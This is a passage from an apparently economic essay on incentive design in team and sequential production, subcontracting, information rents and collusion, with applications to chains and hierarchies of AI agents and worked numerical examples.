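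The owner may then profit from failure. If one agent does nothing and the other works fully, output is 1 and the owner keeps it all. The owner could secretly pay one agent 0.5 to do nothing. That agent would then get 0.5 instead of 0.4, and the owner would keep 0.5 instead of 0.2.

The theorem also depends on output being a single number. Battaglini (2006), in *Joint production in teams*, shows that with enough separate measures of output, a balanced rule can almost always reach an efficient result without unlimited fines. If each agent has one kind of effort, the rule needs three measures for two agents, but only two measures for three or more agents. For a program, the measures might be speed, accuracy and memory use, as long as the agents affect them differently. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, also found that when agents dislike risk, a balanced contract that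 punishes all but one of them after a poor result can sometimes achieve full efficiency.

### When each agent sees the work before its own

In a chain, an agent may be able to see how hard its predecessors worked even if it can't prove this to an outsider. *Efficiency in Hierarchies* (Banerjee and Beggs, 1989) shows that a principal with two agents can use this to obtain the best actions, although the result depends on the actions affecting output in a particular way. *Efficiency in sequential partnerships* (Strausz, 1999) shows that the principal isn't needed. If agents observe their predecessors' actions, some budget-balanced sharing rule makes efficient production the only equilibrium outcome. The agents don't have to report what they saw, and the rule doesn't rely on unlimited fines.

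A simple rule shows how this is possible in the two-agent example. The rule is a reconstruction and may differ from Strausz's formula. Agent 1 works first and receives the first 1.5 units of output. Agent 2 sees *a*₁, chooses its effort and receives everything above 1.5.

If agent 1 put in an effort of 1, agent 2 can do the same, receiving 0.5 and bearing a cost of 0.5. It would do equally well by doing nothing, but we assume it chooses to work. If agent 1 put in only 1 − *d*, the best agent 2 could get by working is −*d*, so it does nothing. Agent 1 therefore gets 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 for full effort. If it puts in less, the output is its own work alone, and it gets *a*₁ − *a*₁²/2, which is less than 0.5. Agent 1 therefore puts in full effort, and the chain reaches the joint optimum.

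This is the only equilibrium outcome. If agent 2 refused to work when indifferent, agent 1 would want to put in slightly more than 1 to persuade it. But agent 1 could always do better by putting in a little less while staying above 1, so it would have no best choice.

The same rule fails if the agents choose simultaneously. When agent 2 works fully without seeing *a*₁, agent 1 can cut its effort to 0.5 and still receive 1.5. In the chain, agent 2 would see the cut and stop. The rule also works for three agents with the same costs if agent 1 gets the first 2 units of output, agent 2 the next 0.5 and agent 3 the rest. Each later agent's share just covers its cost of full effort, so if any agent falls short, further work is unprofitable. In the two-agent chain, the rule could leave agent 2 with some of the gain by also giving it the first 0.25 units of agent 1's share.

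Strausz claims that his rule withstands noise, sabotage, coalitions and renegotiation, so we can test the reconstruction against each.

Small random swings in output do no harm. Suppose luck adds or subtracts up to 0.5, with an average of zero. After full effort by both agents, output is always at least 1.5, so agent 2 still receives 0.5 on average and gains one unit for each unit it adds. With larger swings, the result no longer holds exactly, because some of agent 2's effort would go unrewarded. Lülfesmann's *Team Production, Sequential Investments, and Stochastic Payoffs* finds that two parties who invest in sequence can reach full efficiency even when returns are highly uncertain. When one party's investment can substitute for the other's, the best contract in that model is an option. Agent 2's claim on everything above 1.5 resembles such an option.

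Errors in what agent 2 sees are more dangerous. If its estimate of *a*₁ can be off by up to 0.05 in either direction, with every error equally likely, then an estimate below 0.95 proves that agent 1 slacked. Cutting effort by 0.01 saves agent 1 about 0.01 but creates a 10 percent chance of losing about 0.5, so agent 1 is better off not slacking. But if any effort can produce any estimate, full efficiency is impossible, because either agent 2 sometimes stops after honest work, or it ignores low estimates and agent 1 slacks. Strausz also claims efficiency when agents have incomplete information about earlier actions. Efficiency is easier to achieve if an agent sees some earlier actions exactly than if it sees all of them through a distorted report.

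No agent gains from sabotage under the reconstructed rule, because no agent's share rises when output falls. Two agents can't gain by colluding, since they already reach the highest total, and in the three-agent version no pair can raise its combined payoff at the third's expense. Collusion works differently when a principal pays the agents. *Decentralization and Collusion* (Baliga and Sjöström, 1998) studies agents who work in sequence, know things the principal doesn't and can collude. Because the agents have limited funds, they can't always make the side payments that would maximize their joint gain, so the principal can influence their actions by choosing how to divide the surplus between them.

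Renegotiation looks like the most serious threat, but it wouldn't make slacking worthwhile for agent 1. After agent 1 slacks, work by agent 2 would still add 1 to output at a cost of 0.5, so both could gain from a new deal. Even if agent 1 captured that entire gain, it would end with *a*₁ − *a*₁²/2 + 0.5, which reaches its maximum of 1 at full effort.

If an agent sees another's effort only after all the agents have finished, it can report what it saw but can no longer respond by stopping work. Miller (1997), in *Efficiency in Partnerships with Joint Monitoring*, shows that one such observer is enough for efficiency if there are at least three partners. Any money withheld from an accused partner can go to the partners other than the observer, so the observer gains nothing from a false report. With only two partners, that money goes to the observer, who could slack and blame the other.

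### Three agents and one project

*Optimal incentives for sequential production processes* (2006), by Eyal Winter, analyzes how little a principal can pay and still get every agent to work. The principal sees only whether the whole project succeeds. Each agent has one task, which is certain to succeed if the agent works and less likely to succeed if it doesn't. The project succeeds only if every task does.

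Take three agents, with an effort cost of 1 and a success probability of 0.5 for a neglected task. If each agent sees what its predecessors did, we can again start with the last one. When the first two have worked, agent 3 gets its success payment *v* minus 1 for working and 0.5*v* for slacking, so it needs *v* = 2. If an earlier agent has slacked, the project succeeds at most half the time, and agent 3 would need at least 4 to keep working. It therefore slacks too. Agent 2 knows that slacking would bring agent 3 down with it and cut the chance of success to 0.25, while slacking by agent 1 would cut it to 0.125. Agent *i* therefore needs:

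*v*ᵢ = 1 / (1 − 0.5⁴⁻ⁱ)

If effort is hidden from the other agents, slacking by one doesn't affect the rest, and each needs 2. The total is 4.48 in the visible chain and 6 in the hidden one. (At exactly these payments the agents are indifferent, so the principal would add a little.)

Now suppose success is worth 5 and the agents divide it among themselves in shares of 1.3, 1.5 and 2.2. The table gives each agent's payoff when the agents before it have worked. In the hidden case, the agents after it also work.

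| Agent | Minimum payment, visible | Minimum payment, hidden | Share of 5 | Visible: work or slack | Hidden: work or slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 2.00 | 1.3 | 0.30 or 0.16 | 0.30 or 0.65 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.5 | 0.50 or 0.38 | 0.50 or 0.75 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.2 | 1.20 or 1.10 | 1.20 or 1.10 |

In the visible chain, everyone works and the joint value is 5 − 3 = 2. In the hidden chain, agents 1 and 2 slack whatever the others do, so agent 3 slacks too, and the joint value is 5 × 0.125 = 0.625. No other division would sustain full effort in the hidden chain, because the three agents would need rewards totaling 6 and there is only 5 to divide. Fines for failure wouldn't help, since under budget balance one agent's fine is another's income.

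This illustrates Holmstrom's theorem but doesn't prove it. The theorem covers every project that meets its assumptions, one of which is that effort is a continuous choice, whereas the failure here depends on success being worth 5. If success were worth 6, equal shares of 2 would make full effort an equilibrium even without visibility.

The example also shows that a principal's interest can differ from joint value. When success is worth 5, a principal who paid 4.48 for full effort in the visible chain would keep 0.52, but would keep 0.625 on average by paying nobody, because the project sometimes succeeds anyway. Full effort already gives the higher joint value at 5, but it is better for the principal only when success is worth more than about 5.12.

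Winter (2006) proves in *Co-location and Incentives* that agents get this saving even if each sees only its immediate predecessor's effort. If agent 1 slacks, agent 2 sees it and slacks, and agent 3 then sees agent 2 slack and slacks too. It helps even if an agent sees its predecessor's effort only some of the time. In a two-agent chain with the same numbers, agent 1 needs a reward of 2 if agent 2 never sees its effort, 1.60 if agent 2 sees it half the time and 1.33 if agent 2 always sees it.

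### Who should go last

The last agent needs the largest payment relative to its cost because no other agent sees its effort before choosing its own. Winter (2024), in *Optimal Incentives for Sequential Production*, therefore puts agents with lower effort costs later. If one of the three agents has an effort cost of 2 instead of 1, the payments total 5.62 when that agent goes first and 6.48 when it goes last.

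The tasks that suffer most from neglect should also come late. If one task succeeds only 20 percent of the time when neglected and the other two still succeed half the time, the total is 4.39 with the first task at the start of the chain and 3.41 with it at the end. Putting it at the end gives the last agent a strong reason to work even when nobody is watching, because slacking would probably ruin the project. Many chains can't be reordered freely (code has to exist before anyone can test it, for example), so the results are more useful for deciding which agent should take which position.

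### When visibility saves nothing

In these examples, later agents stop working after someone slacks because their own work has become less useful. Winter gives a case in which slacking makes later agents' work more useful. A project succeeds with probability 0, 1/3, 1/2 or 7/12 when zero, one, two or three agents work. The third worker adds only 1/12, so at an effort cost of 1, it needs a payment of 12.

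Suppose agent 1 slacks. Agent 3 then adds at least 1/6 by working, so its payment of 12 gives it a stronger incentive to work than before. Agent 1 knows that the others will keep working and that it loses only 1/12 of its payment by slacking, so it also needs a payment of 12, as does agent 2. The total is 36 whether or not the agents can see one another's effort. A threat by the others to stop working would save money if agent 1 believed it, but it isn't part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

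Li and Xiong, in *Incentives in Networked Teams*, reach a similar result in a model where agents first prepare, then see others' preparation and decide how much more effort to make. When the agents' efforts can replace one another, it doesn't matter who observes whom. This may be the case for several agents looking for the same bug, while agents building parts that must all work together are closer to the first example.

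Strausz's result can hold even when efforts don't reinforce one another. In the two-agent example, each unit of effort adds the same amount whatever the other agent does. The sharing rule gives agent 2 only the output above a certain level, so agent 2 has nothing to gain from working once agent 1 has slacked, and this creates the threat. A project that can only succeed or fail leaves less room to design such a rule.

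Visibility can raise or lower people's contributions. In *See No Evil*, Steiger and Zultan (2011) had participants decide in turn whether to contribute to a joint project. Participants saw no earlier decisions, only the one just before theirs, or all of them. When contributions reinforced one another, seeing one decision led to about as much cooperation as seeing them all, as the theory predicts, although the benefit took several rounds to appear. When each contribution added the same amount and selfish participants had no reason to contribute, visibility made early participants more generous. But when all earlier decisions were visible, later participants contributed less because they were more likely to have seen someone refuse.

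### A chain in which each step may fail

*Successive Incentives* (Gudmundsson, Hougaard and colleagues, 2023) studies a chain of agents that act in turn. Each agent invests money or effort, which makes its success more likely but never certain. If it succeeds, it adds one unit of value and the next agent gets a turn. If it fails, the process ends and a balanced rule divides the accumulated value among the agents that took part.

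The best such rule for joint value can simply let each successful agent keep the unit it added. Whoever sets the rule doesn't have to know how investment affects the chance of success. But the agents invest less than they would at the joint optimum, because an agent that succeeds also lets later agents add value, and it receives none of the value they add.

For example, suppose a success probability of *p* costs 9*p*²/8. An agent that keeps its one unit picks *p* = 4/9, and the chain adds an expected joint value of 0.4. At the joint optimum, each agent would pick *p* = 2/3, and the chain would add 0.5. Paying agents for their successors' results could make early agents try harder, but under budget balance that money must come from what later agents receive. Gudmundsson and colleagues prove that no balanced rule achieves a higher joint value in equilibrium than this simple one.

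Seeing earlier results therefore isn't enough to reproduce Strausz's solution. An agent in this chain gets a turn only if its predecessor succeeded, so it can never punish a lazy predecessor that got lucky.

### Effort, cost and reward for AI agents

Gudmundsson and colleagues apply their model to Bitcoin, where computers compete to extend a shared record of transactions and effort is computing power. For a language model, effort could mean the computing it uses to reason, search and check its work. But more computing doesn't always mean more useful effort. In Tran and Kiela's experiments, a single agent gained little from a limit above 1,000 thinking tokens, so a token count would be a poor substitute for seeing whether a predecessor had worked carefully.

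Someone other than the model usually pays for its computing. When one owner runs the whole chain, as Cursor did, they can set each agent's budget and read its logs. Hidden effort matters more when a company sells an agent's work, because the company could switch to a cheaper model or shorten the agent's reasoning without telling the customer. In that case, the "agent" in *Optimal incentives for sequential production processes* corresponds to the company, which receives the payment and decides how much to spend.

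Budget balance doesn't restrict the rewards used in reinforcement learning, because a developer can credit every agent with the full value of the team's output without paying out any money. In the first two-agent example, each agent could receive a training reward equal to total output minus the cost of its own effort. Each would then be credited with the full value of any output it added, so its best choice would be an effort of 1. The rewards would add up to 3, although the joint value is only 1. HAPPO and the other methods that train a team on one shared reward already work this way, but the shared reward may leave out the cost of each agent's computing, in which case the agents have no reason to limit it.

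Training reward shapes how a model behaves later, but the model isn't paid it for each job. When several owners divide a customer's fee, budget balance applies to them again, however their agents were trained. Visibility then lowers the necessary payments only if later agents stop, or do less, after a bad handoff. An agent trained to finish whatever it receives might repair the work instead. If agents 2 and 3 in the three-agent project always worked, the minimum payment for agent 1's owner would rise from 1.14 to 2, the same amount as if nobody could see what agent 1 had done.

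## Subcontracting when each agent has private information

The sharing rules for hidden effort covered a whole chain at once, but often nobody can set such a rule. Instead, a customer agrees terms with a contractor, the contractor agrees separate terms with a subcontractor, and each tries to keep as much of the value as it can. Such a chain can lose value at every link, even if everyone works hard and keeps every promise.

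### Successive mark-ups

Suppose a data service costs nothing to run, and customers buy *q* units when the price is 8 − *q*. A single seller's profit is *q*(8 − *q*), which reaches its maximum of 16 when it sells 4 units at a price of 4.

Now suppose the producer sells through a reseller and charges it *w* per unit. The reseller earns (8 − *q* − *w*)*q*, so it buys (8 − *w*)/2 units. The producer earns *w*(8 − *w*)/2, which is highest at *w* = 4. The reseller buys 2 units and sells them for 6 each. The producer earns 8 and the reseller earns 4, for a total of 12.

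With a third company in between, we again work backward from the last seller. If the producer charges *w*, the middle company charges (8 + *w*)/2, and the last seller buys (8 − *w*)/4 units. The producer's best price is still 4, so the middle company charges 6, the last seller charges 7, and customers buy only one unit.

| Sellers in a row | Prices, first to last | Units sold | Sellers' total profit | Customers' gain | Joint value |
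|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 2 | 4, 6 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 4, 6, 7 | 1 | 7 | 0.5 | 7.5 |

Economists call this double marginalization. When the reseller raises its price, the producer loses 4 on every unit that customers no longer buy, but the reseller has no reason to consider that loss. Customers lose too, because they pay more and buy less.

The sellers can bring their combined profit back to 16 if the producer charges the reseller a fixed fee plus the cost of each unit, which is 0 here. The reseller then keeps the full price of every unit it sells, so it sets the same price a single seller would and earns 16 before the fee. Any fee between 8 and 12 leaves both companies better off than they were with the mark-ups. In a longer chain, each seller can make the same deal with the next. Customers still pay 4, so the joint value is 24, compared with 32 at a price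 of 0.

The producer has to know the demand to set the right fee. Suppose the market is equally likely to be strong, as above, or weak, with a price of 4 − *q* and a maximum profit of 4. Only the reseller knows which it is. A fee of 16 earns the producer 8 on average, because the reseller accepts it only in a strong market, while a fee of 4 always earns 4. The producer therefore asks for 16, and nobody serves the weak market.

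The reseller must also be able to pay. If it has only 3 and can't make a binding promise to pay more from its sales, the producer takes the 3 and goes back to charging 4 per unit, so the total is again 12. If neither company knows the demand, a reseller that pays the average profit of 10 in advance loses 6 whenever the market is weak.

### Why private knowledge earns a surplus

An agent's costs, like a market's demand, may be hard to observe. Suppose a job is worth 8 to its owner, and one agent can do it at a cost that only the agent knows and that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. At the joint optimum, the agent always does the job, and the average joint value is 8 − 4 = 4.

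If the owner offers a price *p*, the agent accepts when its cost is below *p*, which happens with probability *p*/8. The owner's expected gain is therefore (8 − *p*)*p*/8. It maximizes this by offering 4, which gives it 2 on average. The agent accepts half the time, and its cost then averages 2, so it keeps an average of 2 when it accepts and 1 overall. Economists call this surplus an information rent, because the agent earns it by knowing its cost when the owner doesn't. The joint value is 2 + 1 = 3.

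Offering 5 would get the job done more often, but the owner would also pay 1 more to every agent that would have accepted 4. Offering 8 would reach the joint optimum but leave the owner with nothing. The benchmark is therefore the second best, which here means the most the owner can keep, 2.

When the size of a job can vary, the owner limits the rent by making the job smaller. Suppose an owner that already has *q* units values one more at 8 − *q*, and the agent's cost per unit is equally likely to be 2 or 4. If the owner knew the cost, it would order 6 units from a low-cost agent and 4 from a high-cost one. But a low-cost agent could claim high costs and gain 2 on each of the 4 units, so the owner would have to pay it a rent of 8 to prevent this. Cutting the high-cost order to 2 units halves that rent. The owner's average gain rises from 9 to 10, while the joint value falls from 13 to 12.

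Now suppose the owner of the job worth 8 hires the agent through a manager, who knows no more about the agent's cost than the owner does. If the owner pays the manager *w* for a finished job, the manager offers the agent *w*/2 and keeps the rest. The owner does best by paying 4, so the manager offers the agent only 2, which the agent accepts one time in four. On average, the owner keeps 1 instead of 2, and the joint value falls from 3 to 1.75. *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives* (Mookherjee, 2006) describes such information rents as cascading through a hierarchy.

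A fixed fee solves this problem too. The owner charges the manager 2 in advance and promises it 8 for a finished job. The manager then offers the agent 4 and earns 4 half the time, so after the fee it breaks even on average. The owner keeps 2, as much as it would earn by dealing with the agent directly.

### When a chain does as well as one central contract

A contractor that can do the job itself has another way to profit at the owner's expense. *Contract Complexity, Incentives, and the Value of Delegation* (Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein, 1997) gives an example with two suppliers, either of which can do the whole job. We assume that each supplier's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8, that the two costs are independent, and that the owner always wants the job done.

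If the owner deals with both suppliers, its best contract works like a second-price auction. The cheaper supplier does the job and receives a payment equal to the other's cost. On average, the owner pays 5.33 and the work costs 2.67.

Suppose instead that the owner pays one supplier, the contractor, a flat sum and leaves it to deal with the other. A contractor with a cost of 6 offers the subcontractor only 3, because its expected gain from offering *p* is (6 − *p*)*p*/8, which is largest at *p* = 3. A subcontractor with a cost of 4 refuses, although it could do the job more cheaply than the contractor. The average cost of the work rises to 3, and the owner has to pay 6 to be sure that the contractor will accept, whatever its cost.

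The owner can fix this by paying the contractor 4 plus half of whatever it pays the subcontractor. An offer of *p* now costs the contractor only *p*/2, so it gains (6 − *p*/2)*p*/8, which is largest when it offers 6, its own cost. In general, the contractor offers exactly its own cost, so the cheaper supplier always does the job. The owner again pays 5.33 on average, so it loses nothing by dealing with only one supplier.

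The share of one half suits this particular range of costs. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) gives a general formula in which the contractor first reports its cost and the share depends on that report. *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts* (Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein, 1995) proves that delegation need not cause additional loss if the owner monitors enough and the parties sign their contracts in the right order, and finds that these conditions are generally necessary.

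*Incentives and Coordination in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee and Reichelstein, 2001) extends the result to hierarchies with several levels and branches. The extension requires top-down contracting, observable subcontracting outcomes and no limits on liability. Contracts pass down the hierarchy, cost reports come back up, and production targets then go down. Each manager's pay increases linearly with their department's performance.

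The example shows what each condition contributes.

**Observable subcontracting outcomes.** The owner has to see either what the contractor pays the subcontractor or how much of the work the contractor does itself. Otherwise, the owner can't pay half the bill and has to go back to the flat sum of 6. If neither supplier can do the other's part, the contractor can't shift work to itself, but it may still make the whole job too large. Mookherjee's 2009 chapter explains that this is because the contractor counts its information rent as a benefit, while the owner counts it as a cost.

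**Top-down contracting.** The contractor has to commit to the owner before it communicates with the subcontractor. A contractor with a cost of 6 then loses 2 if the subcontractor refuses, because it has to do the job itself for a payment of 4. If it can get the subcontractor's answer first, it offers the subcontractor 4 instead of 6 and signs with the owner only after a yes. Nobody does the job when both suppliers have costs above 4, which happens one time in four. The owner could prevent this by paying more, but the contractor would then earn extra for knowing the subcontractor's answer.

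**No limits on liability.** The contractor must also be able to bear a loss. If it can abandon the job whenever the subcontractor refuses, it behaves as if it had asked the subcontractor before signing. A contractor that dislikes risk may stay, but it wants extra pay for bearing it. Mookherjee thinks large companies with ample funds, such as defense suppliers, may meet this condition, but managers inside a firm are less likely to.

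The owner may not know what the agents are able to do. Walton and Carroll (2019), in *When are Robust Contracts Linear?*, study an owner that knows only some of the agent's options and wants the best guaranteed result. Suppose the agent gets a quarter of the output and has a known option that would leave it with at least 1,500 after its costs. The agent will choose a different option only if that leaves it at least as well off, so its quarter must be worth at least 1,500 and the owner's three quarters at least 4,500.

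Walton and Carroll then add a supervisor who hires the agent, and they assume that nobody can receive less than zero. The owner's guarantee is highest when it contracts with the agent directly, lower with a supervisor who knows all the agent's options, and lowest with one who knows only some of them. The supervisor's knowledge therefore doesn't make up for the additional rent.

### Collusion

If the owner pays half of the subcontractor's bill, the contractor and subcontractor both have a reason to inflate it. If they write 8 on an invoice for 6, the owner pays 1 more, and the subcontractor can secretly return the extra 2 to the contractor. The contractor gains 1, which the two can share.

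Dealing with both suppliers directly doesn't prevent collusion either. In a second-price auction, the higher-cost supplier can bid 8, so the winner receives 8 and shares the gain.

Mookherjee's 2006 survey explains why a chain can't do better than central contracts if the same supplier proposes the secret deal in both cases. The owner can always reproduce the chain by offering the other supplier nothing. The owner may do better by offering that supplier a contract, since the supplier can then refuse a bad secret deal and work for the owner directly.

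The value of this alternative depends on the problem. Mookherjee and Masatoshi Tsumagari found that when suppliers have private costs, delegating to one of them is always worse for the owner than contracting with both. Baliga and Sjöström found that when effort is hidden and agents have limited funds, delegation often leaves the owner no worse off. Results also differ among models with one supervisor and one agent, depending on exactly what the supervisor knows.

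A manager who knows both suppliers' costs may help or harm the owner. If the suppliers can replace each other, putting the manager in charge ends the competition between them. If the owner needs their parts together, a lower price for one part leads the owner to order more of both. Unlike separate suppliers, the manager takes this into account. Mookherjee and Tsumagari found that the owner does better with the manager in this case, at least for some distributions of costs, and that the result holds even with collusion.

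### When delegation does better

By the revelation principle, a central contract can match any result of delegation if agents can report everything they know, the owner can process it all and keeps its promises, and no one colludes. The owner collects everyone's information and tells each agent to do what it would have done in the chain. A case for delegation must therefore start from a limit on communication, contracts or commitment.

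In their 1997 paper, Melumad and colleagues limit the number of contingencies a contract can cover. Suppose the contractor and the subcontractor can each report only whether their cost is high or low. The owner's best central contract offers the subcontractor 2 if the contractor reports a cost below 4, and 6 otherwise. A subcontractor with a cost of 2.5 therefore loses the job to a contractor with a cost of 3.

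In the chain, the owner can instead charge the contractor 2 for doing the work itself after a low report and 6 after a high one. The contractor then chooses its offer using what it knows about its own cost, including the part it couldn't report. A contractor with a cost of 3 offers 2.5, which is 0.5 below its cost, while the central offer of 2 is 1 below. The average cost of the work is 2.75 under the central contract, 2.69 in the chain, and 2.67 when reports can be exact.

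Melumad and colleagues prove that, if the conditions for loss-free delegation hold, a chain does at least as well as this kind of central contract for any limit on contingencies. If the owner can observe only total output, the central contract may be better. They do not compare either with a third arrangement, in which the owner contracts with every agent but lets the agents talk to one another and decide how much to produce. According to Mookherjee's 2009 chapter, this third arrangement generally does at least as well as a chain of contracts if the owner can verify the agents' messages at no cost.

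Delegation can also help an owner that can't resist renegotiating. In the example with two possible unit costs, the owner planned to order only 2 units from a high-cost agent. Once the agent has reported a cost of 4, both would gain by raising the order to 4 units. A low-cost agent that expects this has more reason to claim a cost of 4. Paul Beaudry and Michel Poitevin showed that the owner can avoid the problem by offering a price list and letting the agent choose the quantity. The owner then learns the cost only after the agent has produced, when only the payment is left to renegotiate.

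### Restricting what an intermediary may offer

A principal that can't deal directly with the last agent may still control which contracts the intermediary can offer it. In *Delegated Contracting* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2026), the principal approves a set of menus of contracts, the intermediary picks one menu, and the agent chooses a contract from it or declines. Both the intermediary and the agent have private information.

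Their main theorem is that the principal can in this way achieve any result that a central contract could, as long as the agent would still take part and report truthfully after learning the intermediary's information. This condition matters because the intermediary's choice of menu may reveal what it knows. The intermediary only has to find the arrangement worthwhile on average. The basic theorem assumes that the intermediary's information doesn't affect how much the agent values a contract.

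In one application, a seller reaches a customer through an intermediary that can also keep the product. Suppose the intermediary and the customer each value it at anything from 0 to 8 with equal probability. Without restrictions, an intermediary that values the product at 6 asks the customer for 7, so a customer who values it at 6.5 doesn't buy it. The seller does best by charging the intermediary 3.56, which earns it 2.37 on average.

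Thereze and Vaidya combine an agreed resale price with a promise to buy back unsold products. With these values, an intermediary that agrees to resell at 6 pays the seller 4.75. An intermediary that values the product at less than 4 pays 4, agrees to resell at 4 and can return the product for 4 if it doesn't sell, so it has no reason to stay out of the market. The seller now earns 3.33 on average, as much as it would from the best auction between the intermediary and the customer.

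Restricting menus doesn't always lead to the best joint outcome. When two partners own an asset together and their shares are similar enough, a central mechanism can ensure that the partner who values it more ends up with it, without outside money. Thereze and Vaidya prove that no set of menus can do this if one partner must make the other an offer. A partner who values the asset very little would expect to give up its share for too low a price and would refuse to take part.

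When an organization buys through a division that is too willing to spend, and the division's information meets a standard condition, the organization does best to let the division use its preferred menus up to a limit. If high-cost suppliers are more common than low-cost ones, a maximum price for each quantity is enough. Thereze and Vaidya assume that the principal can observe and restrict the contracts, so they leave collusion open, and they also leave open longer chains.

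### Agents that belong to different companies

When one owner runs every agent, as Cursor did, the owner doesn't have to pay them extra to reveal their costs. The problem returns when one company's agent hires another's, because each company may hide what its model and computing cost.

Top-down contracting may be especially hard to enforce between software agents, since an agent could ask many subcontractors for prices before it accepts a job. The customer would have to forbid such requests or make them visible. Liability is easier to arrange if a company with enough money backs each agent. For example, an agent that accepts liability at one of Tomašev and colleagues' firebreaks offers little protection if the company behind it can't pay.

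The signed reports that Tomašev and colleagues suggest could help a customer see subcontracting outcomes. To support the contracts described here, the reports would have to show whether the work was good and either how much the subcontractor was paid or how much of the work it did. A contractor that wants to keep its subcontractor secret may resist disclosing this, and a signed invoice doesn't rule out a secret refund.

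Easier communication doesn't clearly favor either central contracts or delegation. Mookherjee pointed out in 2006 that information technology helps agents report to the center, which favors central contracts, but also makes subcontracting easier to monitor, which favors delegation. Software could also check every offer against an approved menu before an agent sends it. A company can build this check into its own agent, but to apply it to another company's agent, it would need that company's consent or a marketplace that enforces the rule.

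## How many links, and in what arrangement

When each company hires the next, nobody designs the chain as a whole. An owner who runs all the agents can choose how many to use and which of them report to which. That choice determines what each agent sees and who can correct a mistake:

| Arrangement | Who sees what | Who can correct whom |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent sees the whole history | The agent can only correct itself |
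| Line | Each agent sees the handoff from the one before | Each can repair what it receives, but no agent checks the last one |
| Hub | The orchestrator sees every report, and workers see only their briefs | The orchestrator can reject any worker's part |
| Tree | Each planner sees the reports from the level just below | Each planner can correct the level below it |
| Independent agents | Each agent sees only its own part | Nobody, if the last step just joins the parts together |

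The arrangements also differ in how many handoffs information passes through and how much any one agent has to read. Suppose 100 workers each do one part of a job. In a line, the first worker's knowledge passes through 99 handoffs to reach the last. With a hub, each part needs only two handoffs, a brief and a report, but the orchestrator has to read 100 reports. If the orchestrator directs ten planners with ten workers each, every part needs four handoffs, and nobody reads more than ten reports.

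### How losses compound

In 1967, the economist Oliver Williamson argued that what he called control loss limits the size of firms. In his model, each manager directs *s* people, and a fraction α of a subordinate's work serves the manager's purpose. A firm with *n* levels has *s*ⁿ⁻¹ workers at the bottom, and a fraction αⁿ⁻¹ of their work serves the purpose of the person at the top. Each new level multiplies the workforce by *s* but useful output by only α*s*, so eventually a worker's useful output is worth less than the worker's wage.

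The same reasoning applies to AI agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) includes agency costs along a chain in its economics of delegation. If each link loses 3 percent of the value that reaches it, the share left after *n* links is 0.97ⁿ, so five links lose 14.1 percent of the original value and ten lose 26.3 percent.

The 3 percent is only an illustration, and the formula assumes that nobody repairs a loss. If each link catches and repairs 80 percent of its losses, 0.6 percent gets through per link, and ten links lose about 5.8 percent. But some losses can't be detected by the agent that receives them. A worker given a clear brief for the wrong task, for example, has nothing to compare it with. If half of all losses are undetectable and each link catches 80 percent of the rest, 1.8 percent gets through per link, and ten links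 lose 16.6 percent. The formula also leaves out the extra work that checking takes.

The formula also treats losses as independent. If a loss means that the whole job fails, and ten agents running on the same model all fail on the same 3 percent of jobs, then the chain fails on 3 percent of jobs, and adding more such agents doesn't change that. Losses can also be higher than the formula gives if an early mistake makes later ones more likely.

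Links can also lose different amounts. If nine links lose 1 percent each and the tenth loses 20 percent, the total loss is 26.9 percent, about as much as from ten links that lose 3 percent each. Reducing the worst link's loss to 1 percent would cut the total to 9.6 percent, while removing one of the good links would hardly help.

The formula includes only the loss at each link and omits any value the agent adds. A link that loses 3 percent is worth having if its agent raises the value of the work by more than 3.1 percent, before counting the agent's own costs.

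### How much work to give each agent

A tree spares the orchestrator from reading 100 reports, but it adds another round of summaries. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) gives a formula for the trade-off. Suppose an agent that summarizes *b* findings keeps a fraction *Cb*^−δ of them, where *C* is at most 1 and δ measures how quickly summaries get worse as they cover more. In a tree with *k* levels and *b* branches at each, *N* = *b*ᵏ findings start at the bottom, and the number that reach the top is:

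*N* × (*Cb*^−δ)ᵏ = *C*ᵏ*N*^(1−δ)

The number of branches cancels out of the formula. Spreading the findings over more levels makes each summary easier but passes the findings through more summaries, and the two effects offset each other exactly. The number of levels therefore matters only through *C*ᵏ, which falls with each added level unless *C* is 1. With 100 findings, *C* = 0.97 and δ = 0.1, one summary of everything keeps about 61 findings, while two levels with ten branches each keep about 59.

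The result depends on the shape of the curve. If an agent can summarize ten findings without losing any, two levels keep all 100. The paper therefore recommends extra levels only if summaries are nearly lossless up to some size. The best number of branches is then the largest in that range.

A similar trade-off determines how long an agent should keep working before it hands over. The data-processing argument favors a single agent that makes full use of its context. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models an agent that gets less reliable as its context fills up. A fresh agent avoids this problem, but each handoff has its own drawback.

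We can derive the paper's rule from a simple version of the model. If each agent does *m* steps, a handoff cost of *h* adds *h*/*m* to the average cost of a step. Suppose the growing context adds *am*. The total, *h*/*m* + *am*, is lowest when the two parts are equal, which gives:

*m* = √(*h*/*a*)

The paper's example is a ledger with *h* = 0.04 and *a* = 0.002, so the best length is about 4.5 transactions per agent. In our version, agents that do four or five transactions lose 0.018 per transaction, while agents that do either one or 20 lose 0.042 per transaction. The best length grows with the square root of the handoff loss, so quadrupling the loss from each handoff only doubles the best length.

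### An experiment with five arrangements

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the independent system, several agents worked separately, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralized system, an orchestrator assigned work and checked the results over several rounds. In the decentralized system, agents debated one another. The hybrid system was the centralized one with some direct messages between workers.

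The study first appeared in December 2025 with four sets of tasks. A revised version from 2026 adds two more, SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) and Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks). It covers 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had withdrawn one of the nine before the last two sets were added.

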